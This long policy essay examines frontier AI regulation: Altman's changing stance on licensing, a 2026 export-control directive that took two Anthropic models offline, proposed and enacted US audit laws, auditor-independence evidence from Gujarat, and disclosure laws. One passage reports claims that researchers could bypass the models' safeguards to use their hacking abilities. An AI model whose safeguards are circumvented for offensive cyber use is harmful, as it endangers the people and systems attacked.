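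According to the page's summary of the hearing, Altman rejected proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That goes further than the exchange itself, in which Cruz asked about government approval. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set AI standards, he said it could help but wasn't necessary. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary evaluations, Altman said outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process.

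Of the three things Altman asked for in 2023, he still praised outside testing, at least when it was voluntary, but he now opposed prior approval. In his answer to Cruz he did not mention any lighter form of licensing he would accept. A defender could say that he was rejecting only a heavy-handed version, but in 2023 he had called it a "great analogy" when Welch compared an AI licence to the licence for a nuclear reactor, which is among the strictest forms of prior approval.

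At least four explanations fit the change:

- **Politics.** Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. By 2025 Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that anyone on the committee wanted European-style preapproval. Altman has since spoken warmly of a lighter system that the Trump administration offers, calling its voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process", as Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported.
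- **Competition.** Altman told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". An American licence would delay OpenAI without delaying Chinese labs. He had already named this danger in 2023, so the argument was not new, but it had become stronger.
- **The company.** As Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, pointed out, half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left OpenAI by the summer of 2024, and nearly 20% of the company now worked in sales. OpenAI was also restructuring its for-profit business to raise more money.
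- **A change of mind.** Altman told Schatz that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. Later in the hearing he told Senator Eric Schmitt that a long process before release in the EU delayed OpenAI's new products there.

The timing is stronger evidence against Altman than his words are. In 2023 he proposed licensing only for models more capable than GPT-4, and by 2025 OpenAI was selling such models. If he had meant the proposal as he described it, the case for a licence should have been getting stronger. He may have thought the models were still well short of the threshold, but he had never said exactly where it was.

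The reversal is also awkward for those who accused Altman of capture. A company that saw a licence as a valuable barrier in 2023 should have gone on wanting one, unless the barrier had stopped working, perhaps because of foreign competition, or had become impossible to get, perhaps because of the change of government. Altman's defenders would offer the same explanations, so the reversal is weak evidence about his motive in 2023.

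As a rough illustration, suppose someone thought in 2023 that Altman was equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. Suppose also that, in the conditions of 2025, an opportunist had a 90% chance of reversing his position and a sincere executive had a 60% chance. The reversal then raises the probability that Altman was opportunistic from 50% to 60%. Someone who thinks a sincere executive would hardly ever have reversed will end up much more suspicious. Even an opportunist could have been seeking goodwill, with no plan to exclude anyone.

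Capture did not occur under Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress never created the agency and so no policy resulted. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI attempted it. The public record contains fairly good evidence that the company resisted strict rules for its existing products, but only weak evidence that it wanted licensing in order to exclude competitors. OpenAI's private discussions from spring 2023 could change that assessment, especially if they showed where the company wanted to set the licensing threshold and which competitors it expected to fall above it.

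## Does licensing bind the leading labs or protect them?

Licensing can constrain a leading lab more than the other three kinds of rule because it lets officials keep the lab's newest model off the market. Whether it also protects the lab depends mainly on which competitors need a licence too and how easily they can get one. Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023. Even without a licensing law, the US government forced a lab to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026.

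### What a licence would require

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), set out a detailed proposal two months after Altman's testimony. Three of its first six authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper argued that licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. It added that requiring a licence for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

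The authors suggested requiring licences at first for models trained with more computing power than any earlier model, which in 2023 meant about 10²⁶ operations. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and expected regulators to refine it after learning which training runs produce dangerous abilities.

A lab might need two licences, one to train a model and another to release it widely. To release the model, the lab would have to show that it met safety standards. The authors suggested standards such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities, checking how well its developer can control it, letting outside experts examine it, and watching for new risks after release. To train the model, the lab might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks of the training run. The authors wanted this earlier check because thieves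 can steal a model, and a company can use it internally, long before the public sees it.

The imaginary lab Halden might see both benefits and drawbacks in a training licence. An early refusal would save it from spending $400 million on a model it couldn't sell. But officials would gain a say over its research, and a start-up would need their permission before it had anything to show investors.

Licensing requires a lab to prove that its model meets the standards before the model can go on the market. Under ordinary enforcement, the agency has to find and prove a breach, usually while the model stays on sale. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Halden's model breaks into two of forty practice networks, and the evaluators can't tell whether it would do better with more time. An enforcement agency probably couldn't prove a breach from that, but a licensing agency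 could refuse the application.

Evidence was often unclear when Anderljung and colleagues wrote because, as they conceded, nobody had a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because of deep uncertainty and partly because the product is hard to define. A licensing law would have to deal with the developer's own updates and with customers who make a model more capable by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

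The proposal sets no deadline for a decision, so the agency can block a model by never replying. A lab can also lose its licence later. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learn something important about a released model, and they pointed out that financial regulators can usually revoke a firm's licence. Revocation may hurt a lab more than refusal, because by then its customers have built products on the model.

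The authors also warned that even expert regulators can "increase the power of incumbents", and said that whoever designs the rules should actively combat this. They suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, and rules such as a waiting period before a former regulator can work for a regulated company. A subsidy would address the fixed costs described earlier, but it wouldn't shorten the licensing review. A start-up with a year's cash might not survive a ten-month review even if the application were free.

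Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai, whom the authors thanked for comments, was not persuaded. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or do more harm than good, by concentrating power in a way that could not last.

### Could a government enforce it?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would be impractical. Criminals would train models without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and as training became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller runs in more countries.

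Their best evidence is the fall in training costs. Between 2012 and 2019, training a program to recognise images to a given standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that developers could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, for less than $1 million. Training Falcon took 60 days on 384 processors. That comes to about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they quote, $1.44 per processor, but nearly $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10, and thousands of companies could afford either sum.

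Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that a licence only for the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. As costs fall, developers will eventually produce the same dangerous abilities with less computing, and will need no licence if the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations. If the regulator lowers the threshold to keep up, the licence will start to cover smaller companies, and the law will protect the leaders more.

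A delay of a few years may still be useful if people use the time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues compared holding back a dangerous model to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has fixed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of applications ran on one model, attackers could exploit the same weakness in all of them, and every employer using it might reject a job applicant whom the model rated poorly. They saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, and expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise.

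A licensing law could be both unenforceable and a threat to competition, because it could easily stop start-ups that obey it while missing criminals who don't. That would be the worst outcome, since the public would get less competition without much more safety. Better enforcement would improve safety, but it would also keep out unlicensed competitors more effectively.

### Who bears the delay?

In medicine, prior approval doesn't always benefit the first company to apply. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval times for companies that pioneered a new kind of medical device with those for companies that followed them. Approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for pioneers, which implies a wait of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By Stern's rough estimate, the extra 7.2 months cost more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk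 device to market.

Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where the first entrant is approved faster than later ones. As a result, Stern explained in an online discussion on the IGERT 2013 Video Hall, drug approval lengthens the time a pioneer has the market to itself, while device approval shortens it. Device pioneers still have some time alone on the market, so being first remains an advantage, but a smaller one.

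Stern found that device approval times had little to do with technological novelty. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), she attributed the delays to a lack of familiarity with protocol. FDAnews quotes her as saying that drugs are fairly similar to one another and have gone through decades of regulation, while devices vary more and have a shorter history of oversight. On this account, the pioneer is delayed while regulators work out how to review a new kind of product, and its followers benefit.

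AI looks more like devices than drugs in this respect, because regulators have little experience with frontier models. The pioneer in AI is usually one of the leading labs. Suppose Halden applies for a licence on 1 March and waits ten months, and a competitor finishes a similar model on 1 September. If the competitor's review is shorter by the same proportion as in Stern's study, it takes about seven and a half months. Halden's model goes on sale at the start of January and the competitor's in mid-April, so licensing has cut Halden's lead from six months to three and a half. If the competitor doesn't need a licence, it can release its model on 1 September, four months before Halden.

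The comparison with devices is only suggestive, because pioneers may differ from followers in ways that also affect how long approval takes.

Stern's result also covers only companies that reached the approval process, so it can't show how many the process discouraged. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) gives better evidence on that point by examining occasions when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device but not others. Companies then produced more and better new technology in the types with looser rules than in the rest, and the increase was largest among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. An approval requirement can therefore slow the pioneer and still protect it, if the requirement keeps out enough of the small firms that would have followed.

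### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American system of 2026 began as a voluntary one. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. He told agencies to develop a classified way to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

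Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it couldn't shut out only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

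Press reports said a US company had prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

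On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. That week "more than 100 American institutions" got Mythos back, as thezvi noted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, while the public could use neither model. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI accepted a restriction without such a letter. Also on 26 June, it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a short-term step. In July, CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. In the same report, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating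 access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and thezvi calls it an "ad hoc licensing regime". Both descriptions are fair. A lab can legally release a powerful model without showing it to the government first, but Commerce has shown that it can send a letter and have a model off the market the same day. A cautious lab will therefore ask in advance and wait for the answer. It then behaves much as it would under a licensing law, but with less idea of what officials want.

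| | Licence proposed in 2023 | American practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Computing power used in training, at first | A classified measure of cyber capability, or officials' concern about a particular model |
| What the lab must show | That it meets the safety standards | Unpublished |
| Who has to persuade whom | The lab has to persuade the agency | Nobody, formally, until Commerce sends a letter; then the lab has to persuade Commerce |
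| How long it takes | No set limit | Up to 30 days of early access; Commerce kept its order on Anthropic for 18 days |
| How a lab loses permission | The agency revokes the licence | Commerce sends a letter |

The threat behind this system may not survive a legal challenge. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had long advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. If courts decide that Commerce exceeded its authority, labs will have less reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

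CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under freedom of information law and went to court. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government appears not to have released any of them by early December 2026. On paper, the United States still has a voluntary scheme, and the public doesn't know which models it covers.

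### What a discretionary veto does to competition

A veto of this kind scores very high on constraint. If a lab earned $10 billion a year from a model, losing it for 18 days would cost about $500 million in sales, or 50 times the $10 million yearly compliance bill assumed earlier. The lab also can't plan for the loss, because it doesn't know what would provoke a letter or end the ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

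Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It later circulated a bill that would make officials prove their case to a court before blocking a model.

The June directive did not protect Anthropic. It applied only to that company, so competitors could go on selling their models to customers who had lost access to Anthropic's. A government that acts on private warnings also gives companies a reason to report their competitors' weaknesses. Those reports might reveal real dangers, but they might also be exaggerated, and when officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders can't tell which kind they acted on.

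A regular licensing system could protect the leaders more, depending on where officials set the coverage threshold. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, so for now it probably covers the leading labs first. But a small company could reach it with a model built for security work, and unlike California's law, the order doesn't exempt firms with low revenue. If the NSA leaves the threshold where it is, more developers will cross it as training gets cheaper, and the rule will start to slow the companies trying to catch up.

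Keeping a review framework secret can further protect the leading labs. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House previewed its framework for reviewing frontier models to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organizations from left and right object to the confidential process and ask the White House to publish the framework. Stan reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. This is a sensible prediction, because a company that has read the framework can prepare for the review while it is still training its model, and one that hasn't may learn what officials want only after it has finished. But the prediction isn't evidence that a small developer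 has lost business. If Stern is right that unfamiliar procedure causes much of the delay for new devices, publishing the criteria should help pioneers as well as small firms.

Official discretion can also protect companies that don't build models. The trusted partners who get a model early can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software while their competitors wait. If officials choose large, well-known companies as partners, the system will favor those companies even if it treats every AI lab alike.

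Foreign competition weakens any protection that licensing gives the leading American labs. The American order does not make Chinese labs submit their models for review, and the June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, who could turn to Chinese models instead. A licensing law could reduce this disadvantage at home by covering every model on sale in the United States, as FDA approval covers imported medicines. This would give American labs some protection from foreign companies that couldn't get a licence, though a model that anyone can download would be much harder to keep out.

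## How far do required tests and outside audits bind a lab?

A testing law usually constrains a lab less than licensing does, because the lab can release its model whatever the result. The law can still change what the lab does, depending on who runs the test and what follows a bad result. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier labs. The Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter version the same month, and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a national one. None of the three requires a lab to pass a test before releasing a model.

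### From self-testing to a veto

Suppose a law requires an imaginary lab, Halden, to test whether its model can break into practice networks, and lets Halden run the test itself. Halden can't skip the test, and it will have a record that a court or an agency could later request. But its own staff choose the networks and decide how hard to try, and a manager can end the test early to meet a release date.

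If Halden has to hire an outside auditor, it must answer questions from someone who doesn't report to that manager. It will probably write down procedures that used to be informal and fix the obvious gaps before the auditor arrives. It may also look for an auditor who asks easy questions.

If the government licenses auditors, Halden can't hire the least qualified ones. The agency can also revoke an auditor's licence, so the auditor has more to lose than Halden's business. Halden should then expect the auditor to report bad results, which gives it more reason to fix a problem than to argue about it.

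If a failed test blocks release, Halden will test early and leave time for repairs, which is what legislators want. But it will also have strong reasons to train the model to do well on that particular test, press the auditor for a pass, and lobby for a low pass mark. The auditor then does a licensing agency's job, so the arguments about delay and discretion under licensing apply here too.

How far an audit binds a lab also depends on what the auditor checks. A compliance audit checks whether Halden did what its safety framework promised, so Halden could pass with a dangerous model if it had promised little. A model evaluation checks what the model can do. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Greg Ryan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Donnie Fowler, who likened the Illinois audits to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and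 rebuilding it. Fowler was complaining about the burden, but his comparison also suggests that the evaluations would find more.

### When the lab picks and pays its auditor

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from Halden and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report that loses the contract costs the auditor $10 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $60 million in other business, the expected cost of leniency is $3 million, which leaves the auditor $7 million better off than if it had written the harsh report.

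Legislators often forbid labs to make an auditor's fee depend on the result. This helps a little, but Halden can still pay the full fee and hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes the result.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year randomized trial with 473 factories. About half kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

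- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the difference came from their incentives, not from which auditors took part.

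Better auditing also led the factories to cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The heaviest polluters cut the most.

In the example of Halden's auditor, assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove most of the $10 million cost of a harsh report. Repeat tests would raise the cost of a lenient one. If they raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 25%, the expected cost of a lenient report would rise from $3 million to $15 million.

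The reform would be harder to apply to AI than to air pollution. A second technician can measure the same gas from the same chimney, but a second evaluator may get more hacking ability out of a model by using better prompts or more computing power, so a different result is weaker evidence that the first evaluator cheated. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, whereas with five labs and four auditors, random assignment would soon send each auditor back to a lab it had offended. And because the trial tested the changes as a package, it doesn't establish how well any one of them would work alone.

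### What the American texts require

The national proposal began as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft proposed federally licensed auditors called independent verification organizations. The sponsors then reworked its frontier AI provisions into H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

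The governor of Illinois signed S.B. 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Massachusetts requirements come from an amendment to an economic development bill, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | Massachusetts amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that need an audit | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | "Large frontier developers" |
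| Frequency | Every six months | Yearly; for the largest labs, also a licensed assessment at least every six months | Yearly, from January 2028 | Yearly, plus an evaluation of the models at least every 120 days |
| Who licenses auditors | A Commerce Department center | A Commerce under secretary, for the licensed assessments only | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the amendment itself |
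| After a bad audit | The lab answers the report; the auditor refers imminent danger to the Attorney General | The lab answers the report; the auditor refers imminent danger to Commerce, which can suspend the model | The lab publishes the results | The findings become public, but the state can't use them to stop development |
| Preemption | State laws on model development, for three years | State rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Local AI rules | None in the amendment itself |

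Both federal texts cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Massachusetts amendment uses the coverage threshold in the bill it amends. An earlier version of the state's proposal applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50.

The FRONTIER Act relaxes the June draft's audit rules for medium-sized labs but extends them to well-funded start-ups. The bill requires licensed auditors only for labs that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A lab with steady sales of $600 million a year would have needed a licensed auditor under the draft but would need only an ordinary one under the bill. A start-up that sells $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would not have needed an audit under the draft. Under the bill it would need one every year, because its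 three-year totals are $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in AI spending.

When the Illinois law was still a bill, a legislator named Curran questioned who would do the audits. He saw nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then specified who may audit and what an audit must include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York legislators passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. That suggests at least some companies expected audits to be a burden.

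Of these measures, only the Illinois bill had become law by early December 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits start, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the Massachusetts bill had been in a conference committee since 30 July. The House version has no frontier AI provisions. The bill fails unless both chambers agree on a text by 5 January, and the governor would also have to accept it. Anthropic praised the proposal, while OpenAI preferred the Illinois model.

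LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to two committees in July. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate Senate bill that they might introduce the following week. Gold's sources thought it was the only proposal with a chance before 2027.

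If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override the state audit laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill would preempt. The bill would preempt state rules for developers of every size but impose duties on only some of them. A lab with $600 million in yearly sales that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would no longer need the Illinois audit and would not need a federal one. The largest labs would have to do more than Illinois requires, but if Massachusetts had enacted its version, the federal bill would replace that state's outside evaluation every 120 days with one every six months.

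### How independent would the auditors be?

None of these texts assigns auditors to labs, so each lab would choose its own. They do include weaker versions of the other Gujarat reforms.

Massachusetts comes closest to central payment. Its attorney general would arrange government or pooled funding for evaluators if the legislature provided the money, and until then the labs would pay market rates. The amendment also requires evaluators to be financially independent of the lab. That may be hard to satisfy with so few customers, since an evaluator with five clients paying equal amounts gets 20% of its income from each.

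The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. It also changes the rules for revoking an auditor's licence. The June draft required the government to revoke the licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the auditor had given warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to make. This is an improvement, although some auditors may protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of.

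Both federal texts also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. An auditor with $20 million in assets might refuse the work without that protection, because it couldn't pay for a billion-dollar accident. But the risk of being sued is one reason for auditors not to write lenient reports, and the immunity removes most of that risk.

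### What happens to a lab that does badly?

Suppose Halden has grown large enough to need a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, and the auditor finds its safeguards against hacking inadequate. The auditor must send the report to Halden and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Halden can't hold it back. Halden then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The auditor has another week to sign an opinion on whether those actions are enough. By day 30, Halden must send that opinion to Commerce and publish the report, though it may redact trade secrets and security details.

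The bill doesn't expressly require Halden to make the fixes, though Commerce might be able to add that duty by regulation. Halden can be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or give it access, but not for a bad audit result alone. The bill does require labs to follow their own safety frameworks, so if the auditor finds that Halden broke a commitment in its framework, Halden could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If Halden followed its framework but the auditor finds the framework too weak, there is no penalty unless the framework also fell short of Commerce's minimum requirements.

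The Illinois audit checks a lab against its own standards, which gives the lab a reason to keep them vague. A lab that promises to retest its model "as appropriate" can hardly fail, whereas one that promises to retest every month can fail by missing a month. The fines are also small relative to the labs' revenue. Even the $3 million maximum for a later violation is 0.6% of revenue for a lab that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and 0.006% for one with $50 billion.

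The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a veto when an auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, then for 90 days at a time after a full finding. A willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. The power to suspend covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit.

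This power is narrower than the one a licensing agency would have. If an auditor thinks a model's dangers outweigh its benefits but sees no imminent catastrophe, the lab can keep selling the model. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* made a similar point about the June draft, which gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

The emergency power would also be more orderly than the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Commerce would have to give the lab its reasons and say what would end the suspension. The lab could ask for a hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order. But until Commerce issued a final order, the lab could challenge the preliminary one in court only on constitutional grounds. The bill forbids federal officials to use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could still try to rely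 on a different reason.

A model may also reach customers before any outsider has examined it, because audits happen at set intervals rather than before each release. If Halden's evaluator finishes on 1 March and Halden releases a new model on 2 March, the Massachusetts rule could allow almost four months before the next evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act the gap could be six months, though an auditor must disclose within a week of learning about new capabilities that its last report is no longer safe to rely on, if those capabilities make it so.

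### Could audits shield the leading labs?

Like other fixed costs, an audit takes a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. Suppose one costs $5 million, including the time the lab's engineers spend on it. The Massachusetts version would require at least three evaluations a year as well as the compliance audit. If each evaluation also cost $5 million, a lab with $500 million in annual revenue would pay at least $20 million, or 4% of that revenue. That is a noticeable disadvantage, but probably not enough to drive the lab out of the market.

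One $5 million audit would equal a quarter of revenue for the start-up with $20 million in sales and $400 million in yearly AI spending, but it would raise that spending by only 1.25%.

A shortage of auditors could do more harm than the price of an audit. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom concedes that only "a few independent labs" are working on measuring AI. Fathom developed the idea of independent verification organizations and wants Congress to build a system on them, so it has no obvious reason to understate the number. If the leading labs book the best auditors years ahead, a new competitor may have to wait for an audit.

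The effect of the wait depends on what happens to a lab without an audit. If the law blocked release, a shortage of auditors would keep the newcomer out of the market, just as a slow licensing agency would. In Illinois, the newcomer can release its model without an audit and risk a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that crosses the $5 billion threshold after the system has started gets 90 days to hire a licensed auditor, and the fines for missing the deadline could reach $30 million a month. For the first labs, the duty begins only a year after the government licenses an auditor with room for a client, and it never begins if no auditor qualifies.

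Legislators have noticed the shortage of auditors. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly report on how many licensed auditors exist and what keeps others out of the business, while Massachusetts would fund new evaluators. A licence protects existing auditors from competitors too, so a strict standard could make the shortage worse.

The required tests may favor the leading labs. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs must draw on widely accepted industry practices, and auditors must follow generally accepted methods. Because the field is so new, the largest labs developed many of those practices. An auditor who has spent three years examining those labs will probably ask a newcomer for the same documents and the same kinds of test. A newcomer with an unusual but equally safe design would have to spend time explaining it to the auditor.

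The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk could also help companies with many customers. Under that definition, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each have a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A model that brings its users $10 billion in benefits passes, while one that brings $50 million fails. Auditors might not apply the test so mechanically, but a popular model still starts with an advantage.

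The best reply to these worries is that the bills cover only a handful of firms. CSIS counted only three models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and the spending and revenue thresholds could reduce the number of developers further. Almost all small companies are exempt, so the audits raise only the leaders' costs. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, so regulators couldn't gradually extend the audits to smaller companies as they might with a licence.

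This reply is strong for start-ups that build on other companies' models or train small ones of their own, but weaker for the few companies close to catching the leaders, which would cross the thresholds just as they became serious competitors. An exempt start-up might also want a voluntary audit to reassure a hospital or a bank, and would then have to compete with the largest labs for the same few auditors.

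## How strongly do disclosure duties constrain a lab?

A disclosure duty usually constrains a lab less than an outside audit does, because the lab writes its own safety policy and nobody else has to check that the lab follows it. The duty can still bind, since the state may fine a lab that breaks its published policy. California has had a law of this kind since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules, which go well beyond disclosure, have applied since August 2025, but officials could not enforce them for the first year.

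### What labs must publish and report

California's S.B. 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A developer above the $500 million revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it prevents theft of the model and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. Its report on each new model must summarize its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of internal risks, normally every three months.

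New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act copies most of California's definitions but gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the Act doesn't let the regulator reject a model as unsafe. But the regulator can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

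The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, as CSIS explains. Above 10²⁵ operations, developers must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only broadly, so a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers that don't sign the Code have to show that they comply in some other way. Much of what signatories write under the Code goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public.

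| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
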